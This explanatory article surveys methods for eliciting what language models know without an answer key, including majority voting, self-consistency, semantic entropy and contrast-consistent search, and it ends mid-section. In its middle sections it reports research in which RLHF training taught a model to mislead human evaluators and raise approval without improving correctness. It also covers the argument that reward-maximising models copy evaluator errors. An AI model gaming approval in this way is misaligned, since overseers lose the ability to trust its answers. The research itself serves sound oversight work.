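# Eliciting what AI models know without ground truth, and the risk of rewarding certainty

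## What does it mean to elicit knowledge without an answer key?

Large language models are neural networks that learn a great deal about the world while learning to predict text. Eliciting knowledge from such a model means getting it to report or use what it already knows or can do. It's easy to check whether this has worked when someone has the correct answers. Often nobody does, and those tend to be the questions on which developers most want a model's judgement, such as whether a long program contains a flaw or whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Researchers have developed methods for such questions that need no correct answers. These methods tune a model, or a tool for reading one, using quantities computed from the model alone, such as the probability it gives an answer or how often it repeats that answer. The risk is that a confident, consistent mistake can score as well on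 these quantities as the truth.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name. In its main example, a model predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, the footage can look fine while something terrible happens off screen. The model may hold information about what happened that the footage doesn't show, and the problem is how to train it to report that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as translating between the AI's picture of the world and a human one.

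### When the model does better than its checkers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a small real case. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man wrote. Five human annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, where guessing gets 50%. A pretrained Llama model got about 80% right when its prompt included other pairs with correct labels. It scored lower when the prompt used the annotators' labels instead. The annotators had labelled 48 examples for this purpose and got only 53.8% right.

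Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, later reran the task and found that correctly labelled examples helped less. Their model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with roughly 65% in the original, and about 78% with correctly labelled ones. They weren't sure why the results differed, though the format of the prompt may be part of it. In both studies the model did much better than the people. They also found that examples with random labels made the model significantly worse than no examples, and labels that are right 53.8% of the time are close to random. So the harm in this case may come mostly from noise rather than from a particular human misconception.

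Misconceptions are a bigger worry than random slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as a noisy measurement of a true value, with both random and systematic error. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic errors form a pattern that models learn in training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied how much of this error models learn. They had small models write error-prone answers to maths problems, database queries and general instructions, then trained larger models to imitate them. The larger models outperformed the small ones on all three tasks, so they can't have copied every error, but they still did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers.

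*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the extreme case, in which an idealised model earns as much reward as possible under any circumstances and an evaluator rewards whichever answer they believe. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every such model ends up answering as the evaluator would, mistakes included, because an honest answer would earn less reward wherever the evaluator is wrong. Real models fall short of this ideal, which may be why the larger models that Ye and colleagues trained kept only some of their teachers' errors.

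Correct labels don't fully solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues describe an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, the labels fit the rule "is this code correct?" and the rule "would the engineer call it correct?" equally well. The two rules give different answers only on code whose flaws the engineer can't spot.

Asking people to rate answers instead of writing them runs into the same limit. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to get high ratings may learn falsehoods the raters can't catch. They doubted that larger models would fix this, because the problem is what training rewards. Some researchers respond by training on easy questions with known answers, hoping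 the skill carries over to hard ones, but Burns and colleagues used no human labels.

### What "knowing" means here

Ground truth means the correct answers, known independently of the model under study. In the blog experiment, it is what the bloggers reported about themselves. In most experiments in this area, researchers take questions that have an answer key, withhold the key from the method, and use it only to score the result. Nobody can do that scoring in real use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that a method may therefore fail without anyone noticing until the failure is catastrophic.

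Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its outputs express it. Friedl and colleagues use "latent" to mean hidden from the people who ask the questions. In their example, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human. Both have the same data, but the human can't read it, and the drone's software may have a much better estimate of the shape and distance of nearby objects. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives what the model considers most probable, so a model with wrong beliefs can be honest but untruthful. Elicitation aims for honest answers, and how truthful those answers are depends on how much the model knows.

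A model's output can differ from what it represents internally. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by placing a series of wrong answers before each new question. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of its outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations did not fall (82.1% without the misleading text, 83.8% with it). The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so this is weak evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides a cleaner test, using models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

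Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure the gap between a model's internal and external knowledge. For each question, they pair correct answers with incorrect ones and count how often a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. Scores from the model's output probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores from a probe on its activations measure internal knowledge. Across three models, the internal figure was higher by 40% on average, with a range of 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about which answers are correct. But the probe learned from about 2,000 questions with known answers, so the result leaves open whether anyone could find that information without labels.

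Elicitation also differs from teaching, though the line is blurry. Shrivastava and colleagues found that with about 2,000 training examples, simple label-free methods came close to training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten more points, while the label-free methods improved less, and mostly not at all. They say a training run of that size probably teaches the model something new, which elicitation cannot do.

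### What people tune, and on which signals

The smallest change developers can make is to the prompt, including any worked examples in it. Training a probe also leaves the model unchanged. In contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, the probe learns to give a statement and its negation opposite and confident scores. Developers can also adjust a set of training labels. Wen and colleagues have a model label a dataset, search for the labels that best predict one another, and then train on the result as if it were correct. Such labels are called pseudo-labels. Another option is to change the model itself, such as by rewarding it for answers that match its own majority answer. Developers can also tune an auditor, which is a person, AI agent or explanatory tool that examines a model and reports on its knowledge, its goals or anything it hides.

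Methods for eliciting knowledge without an answer key rely mostly on confidence, agreement and coherence. Confidence is the probability that a model or probe assigns to its own answer. Agreement is how often separate answers to the same question match, whether they come from one model or several. Coherence is how well answers to different questions fit together. In the blog task, for example, labels that attribute both post A and post B to the man are incoherent. All three are measurable stand-ins for truth, and inaccurate labels can score well on each. Wen and colleagues note that giving every example the same label makes the labels easy to predict from one another, so they add logical checks to prevent this. Passing those checks is still weak evidence of accuracy, since their human annotators were perfectly consistent on the blog task but only 60% accurate.

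### Ten samples of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model which record label a little-known singer recorded for, and asks ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. Six samples name label A, three name B and one names C. The top answer has 60% support. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. With *p* for each answer's share of the samples, the formula is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.3 bits.

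Ten identical answers would give 0 bits, and an even spread over three answers would give about 1.58. The only inputs are the three shares. Which label the singer actually recorded for appears nowhere in the calculation, so the figures stay the same whatever the truth is:

| Right answer | Top answer's support | Entropy | Samples that are right | Samples that are right if all ten become A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
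| A | 60% | 1.3 bits | 60% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 1.3 bits | 30% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 1.3 bits | 10% | 0% |
| None of them | 60% | 1.3 bits | 0% | 0% |

Gekhman and colleagues asked their models about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. All 1,000 were wrong for 56% of the questions. Their probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one for 9% of the questions, even though the model never produced it in those 1,000 answers.

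Support of 60% can still be useful evidence. If answers with that much support had usually been right in the past, it would be reasonable to lean towards A, but compiling that record requires an answer key.

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while calibration is how closely stated confidence matches that share. A model that claims 60% confidence on a hundred questions and gets sixty right is well calibrated. If it claimed 95% confidence on the same answers, it would be just as accurate but poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a model that says 50% every time is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which are which. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political statements that have no objectively right answer.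 A sensible method would give the political statements middling scores. Some label-free methods sorted the maths well, scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but every label-free method they tried was about as confident on the politics as on the maths.

Measuring support also differs from optimising it, because training a model to raise support changes its answers in whatever way raises the number most easily. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it the target. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, demonstrated this for training on human approval (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Problems in their programming task had 34 tests on average, but they rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest, because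 they had seen human evaluators rely on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Training raised approval by about 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The strength of the optimisation matters too. Ye and colleagues found that training on unreliable comparisons helped only if they held the model close to its starting point.

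The last column of the table shows what happens to the ten samples if training rewards the model for matching its own majority until all ten name A. Support is now 100% and entropy is zero in every row. If A was right, accuracy has risen from 60% to 100%, and if B was right, it has fallen from 30% to 0%. Either way, the four dissenting samples, which gave a reader some reason to doubt A, are gone. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels, such as a wrong majority answer, as the main cause of collapse, the stage of a long training run at which accuracy falls while the signal stays high.

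## When do confidence and agreement show that an answer is right?

Confidence and agreement are only measurements until someone trains a model to raise them. In the record-label example, 60% support for label A is evidence for A only if a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to get that much support.

### Majority votes

The best-known argument for trusting agreement is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number of people each choose between two answers. Each person has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is right more often than any one of them, and adding people pushes its accuracy towards 100%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out these assumptions and notes that shared errors can erode the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

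With five people who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. For *p* = 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time.

| Each person is right | Majority of 5, independent errors | Majority of 25, independent errors | Majority of any number, identical errors |
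|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% | 70% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 40% |

Voting amplifies the voters' existing tendency, so if they are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. If they all make identical errors, a vote just counts one opinion several times. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes three AI-generated trading signals whose errors were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.96. A majority of independent signals with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal.

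The 50% threshold applies only when there are two possible answers. On an open question, wrong votes can be split among several answers. If five people are each right 40% of the time and no two of them ever give the same wrong answer, the most common answer is right whenever at least two people are right, which happens 66% of the time. The accuracy of the vote therefore depends on how often voters err and whether they make the same errors.

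### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking several models once each, rather than one model several times, should make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent they are on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that two models both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, where picking at random would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a wrong option that tempts every model will mislead a vote, whatever makes it tempting.

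The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

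A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* voters have an average error correlation of *r* between pairs, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% in a simulation with independent errors. The answer key here was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and some items are open to dispute, so part of the shared "error" may be reasonable disagreement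 with the key. The shortfall was smaller on two other datasets (14 and 7.6 points instead of 22), but on both of them the best single model beat the panel.

Shared errors also limit what voting can achieve, because a vote can't pick the right answer if no model gave it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the gap suggests that pairwise correlations can miss errors that the whole group shares.

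A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The results are better when wrong answers can vary widely. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write twelve solutions to each problem. On 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition, the model's own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of different models was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible when choosing among those solutions. The difference is only six problems, but the panel also did better on 674 olympiad problems (72.6% against 65.4%). On graduate-level science questions,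 the gain was 2.6 points, small enough to be chance.

Liu also measured how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it did on 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the science questions had only four options each, while MMLU-Pro has ten.

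Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce the errors they share. Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. With independent errors, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and with complete overlap, 5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this joint error rate for 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using probes trained on correct labels. Pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the joint error rate rose slightly. Much of the joint error came from how often each model was wrong on its own, which choosing a different family doesn't fix.

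### When one model keeps giving the same answer

Repeated samples from one model are even less independent, since they all come from the same network. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students had drawn from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Accepting every majority answer would have given an error rate of 52%, so requiring 80% agreement barely helped.

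GPT-4.1 is an old model, and in these runs it answered without reasoning first. Ding also tried three newer Claude models on 48 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all these error rates. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority choice stayed the same across orders on only 56% of questions.

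Many error detectors rely on agreement among a model's sampled answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, is probably the best known. It takes several samples and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy of the groups and treats high entropy as a sign of a likely error.

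*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied between samples and on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected those errors for agreement between samples. The result matters because, across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may increasingly be ones that resampling can't catch.

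Probes trained on correct labels also did worse on repeated errors, though they stayed well above guessing (0.75 to 0.86). Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found. They used questions with a short list of options and counted only those that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the Llama model got right.

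A model can also be highly confident in a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after some unrelated text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Two different pieces of added text led to the same confident errors much more often than chance would predict. The added text was meant to provoke mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

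Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions seems to make it more confident in its wrong answers. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

### Long answers

Most of these results concern answers of a few words. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested how well the probability a model assigns to its whole answer ranks answers by reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers, it scored 0.57 for a Llama model and 0.64 for a Gemma model. On summaries and long answers to medical questions, it scored −0.01 and −0.10. This is unsurprising because a long answer can be phrased in a huge number of ways, so its probability depends heavily on length and wording, and one number has to cover many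 claims, some of which may be true and others false.

Splitting a long answer into single claims avoids some of this. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so for model-written texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. They compared semantic entropy and other label-free scores with probes trained on short questions with known answers. Neither type was consistently better across models and subjects. Performance was modest overall, and some methods performed close to chance on some subjects.

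### Do coherent answers tend to be true?

Another option is to compare answers to different questions. If a model's answers place one town both north and south of another, at least one answer is wrong. But philosophers have found serious problems with inferring that answers are probably right because they fit together well.

*What Price Coherence?*, a 1994 paper by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, gives the example of a detective who has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. But a credible witness reports seeing him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better. But the new set contains all the old beliefs plus another that could be false, so it is less likely that all of them are true.

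Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence*, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when factors such as size are held equal and the sources are independent and each somewhat reliable. Holding size equal matters because the more coherent set in the comparison above is also larger, which could make that comparison unfair.

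Coherence can still be evidence, under the right conditions. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty, and that each of two witnesses names the guilty one 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If they independently name the same suspect, the probability that they are right is

0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × (0.6 / 9)²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

If the second witness copies the first, the chance that they are right stays at 40%. If both name suspects at random, their agreement leaves it at 10%. The agreement looks the same in all three cases. A single model that answers a hundred related questions is more like one witness telling a long story than a hundred independent witnesses.

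Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a coherence check can miss. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, we know without an answer key that they share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they are wrong even though they are coherent and agree with each other. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, checking for contradictions caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the test. The rest were these consistent reversals, which no check for contradictions can detect. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

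Coherence checks suit forecasting because nobody knows the right answers until the events happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts obey the rules of probability. One of their measures is the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistencies. For example, if a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. The researchers compared this measure with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. The two correlated strongly on some of the checks, including one on conditional probabilities.

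That makes consistency useful for choosing between forecasters. It's weaker evidence about any single forecast, because a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. The choice of check also matters. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the test that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails the test that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster that is certain of a detailed, consistent and entirely false account of next year would pass every consistency test.

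### When each signal is informative

A simple way to judge a signal is to divide how often right answers show it by how often wrong answers do. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the new odds once the signal appears, so a ratio of 1 means the signal is worthless. The results from Ding and Kohli contain enough detail to work it out:

| Signal | Right answers that show it | Wrong answers that show it | Ratio |
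|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agrees with itself at least 80% of the time | 83% | 71% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini does the same after reasoning step by step | 73% | 39% | 1.9 |
| All nine models on Kohli's panel agree | 40% | 10% | 3.9 |

If an answer started with a 50% chance of being right, agreement would raise that chance to 54%, 65% and 80% respectively. The rows come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but they show how much the value of agreement can vary.

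A model's confidence is good evidence that an answer is right when the model is less sure of its mistakes than of its correct answers. This is most plausible for short answers to questions like those on which someone has already checked its confidence. Agreement between samples from one model is informative when the model's errors are guesses that vary between samples, but it is weak evidence when the model has a settled misconception. Agreement between models is stronger evidence if each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and if their wrong answers differ, as they tend to on open-ended maths problems. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but passing a coherence check is evidence that an answer is right only if false answers would probably have failed it.

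Calculating any of these ratios requires an answer key. For questions that nobody can answer, people have to assume that a ratio measured on easier questions still holds. That assumption is weakest where models share a misconception that the easier questions don't test.

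## What do probes trained without labels find?

A coherence check can also serve as a training objective. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite scores. A probe that separates true statements from false ones would do this, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method depends on the assumption that few other patterns in a model's activations have the same property, and much of the later research has tested that assumption.

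### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, and the researcher doesn't need to know the answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair of texts, one true and one false, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher records its activations at the end of each text.

These activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Without a correction, a probe could detect only the last word. Normalisation removes most of this difference by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

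The probe then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true:

*p* = σ(θ · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of normalised activations, θ holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This probe is linear, meaning it measures how far the activations lie along a single direction. Researchers call that direction a truth direction if position along it separates true statements from false ones.

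Call the probe's probability for the "Yes" text *p*⁺ and its probability for the "No" text *p*⁻. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, the square of the smaller probability, which is zero only when the probe gives one of the texts a probability of 0.

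A trained probe gives two estimates of the chance that the answer is yes, *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and CCS averages them. If the "Yes" text gets 0.8 and the "No" text gets 0.4, the average is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7, so the predicted answer is yes.

### What the loss rewards

These are the costs of some possible outputs for the question about cats:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes" text) | *p*⁻ ("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
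|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS needs both the consistency loss and the confidence loss because each has a degenerate solution on its own. A probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss. But a probe trained only on the confidence loss could bring it to zero by calling every text false.

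However, the loss penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose the question is whether a fair coin landed heads, and the model has no information about it. An answer of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while a baseless 0.9 gives only 0.01. With an answer key, the usual squared error would favour 0.5. Its loss would still be 0.25, but the loss for 0.9 would be 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, or 0.41 on average.

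A probe that expresses ignorance by giving both texts 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, which is lower than if it gave both 0.5, even though the two probabilities add up to only 0.8. This happens because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) used a corrected version that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

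### Which side is true?

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, although one answer is right and the other is wrong, because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ never changes the loss. A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

Burns and colleagues used the answer key to get around this. They scored each probe twice, swapping which output counted as "true" the second time, and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the key for only one choice per test set, but it also means that no probe can score below 50%.

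They also described a way to tell which side is false without labels. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "Cats are reptiles" on the other. If the probe tracks truth, one of these statements is false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false too, and whichever side it falls on is the false side. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method depends on the model representing the truth of combined statements, and it wouldn't show that the probe tracks truth in the first place. If the probe tracked one person's beliefs, the same method would identify the side with the claims that person rejects.

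### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic labels and common-sense questions. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without examples. They calibrated the prompted answers by shifting the cut-off until both answers were equally common. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

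The gain from CCS over prompting varied a lot between models. It was almost 13 points for T5 (71.5% against 58.8%), but CCS did about two points worse on RoBERTa. These are old models, and the results matter now mainly as evidence that a probe can find something related to truth without labels.

Some of the smaller tests are stronger evidence for that than the averages are. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so it can't have relied entirely on something specific to reviews. In another test, the researchers put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, where the model's final output was unlikely to reflect it. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's outputs.

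The test with misleading prompts is harder to interpret. Wrong answers placed before the question reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs but not the probe's. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating errors. The probe's accuracy also held up only when it read activations from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input; in the decoder, which produces the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Stronger evidence comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, where label-free probes were among those that recovered knowledge from models trained to make errors.

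Burns and colleagues had made the two answers equally common in all of these datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that unbalanced answers can make the method fail. One possible explanation is normalisation. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the answers are yes, the average over the "Yes" texts is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 90% are yes, the average is 0.8, so true "Yes" texts end up at 0.2 and false ones at −1.8. The variance along the direction drops from 1 to 0.36, which makes it easier for another feature to stand out more than truth. If every answer is yes, normalisation removes the truth signal completely. Without labels, a user may not know whether the answers are balanced.

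### Any yes-or-no pattern can satisfy the loss

The loss doesn't determine which side is true, or even whether the probe tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score while its answers follow any pattern.

Pick any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and call its value *h*. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The proof has three steps:

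1. The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
2. Either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0, so the smaller of them is 0 and the confidence loss is 0 too.
3. The averaged prediction is [*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] / 2 = *h*.

The total loss is zero, the lowest value possible, and the probe's answers match the rule exactly. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" both have 14 letters, so this probe would answer yes to both with complete confidence.

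Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with any level of confidence. It shows that any probe can be altered to fit any target pattern of answers without changing its loss. The new probe differs from the old one only where the old answer doesn't match the pattern. There, *p*⁺ is replaced with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. This changes the averaged prediction from, say, 0.7 to 0.3, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays the same because it depends on the square of *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1, and the replacement only changes the sign of that expression. The corrected confidence loss also stays the same because it uses the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and the replacement only reorders those four numbers.

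This proof requires the corrected confidence loss, but its conclusion also holds for the original loss, because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on the mismatched questions also reverses those answers and leaves the original loss unchanged. The ambiguity about which side is true is the special case in which every answer is reversed.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute them from a model's activations or that training would find them. For example, a model is unlikely to represent whether a question has an even number of letters. A linear probe with thousands of weights might still fit that pattern on a few hundred training questions, but it would probably fail on new ones. The patterns that a probe might realistically find instead of truth are those the model represents prominently. Which pattern training finds depends on the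 model, the prompt and the details of the optimisation, and the loss gives no reason to expect it to be truth.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, after adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to about 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts by their last word, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model's activations still contained the information about the reviews.

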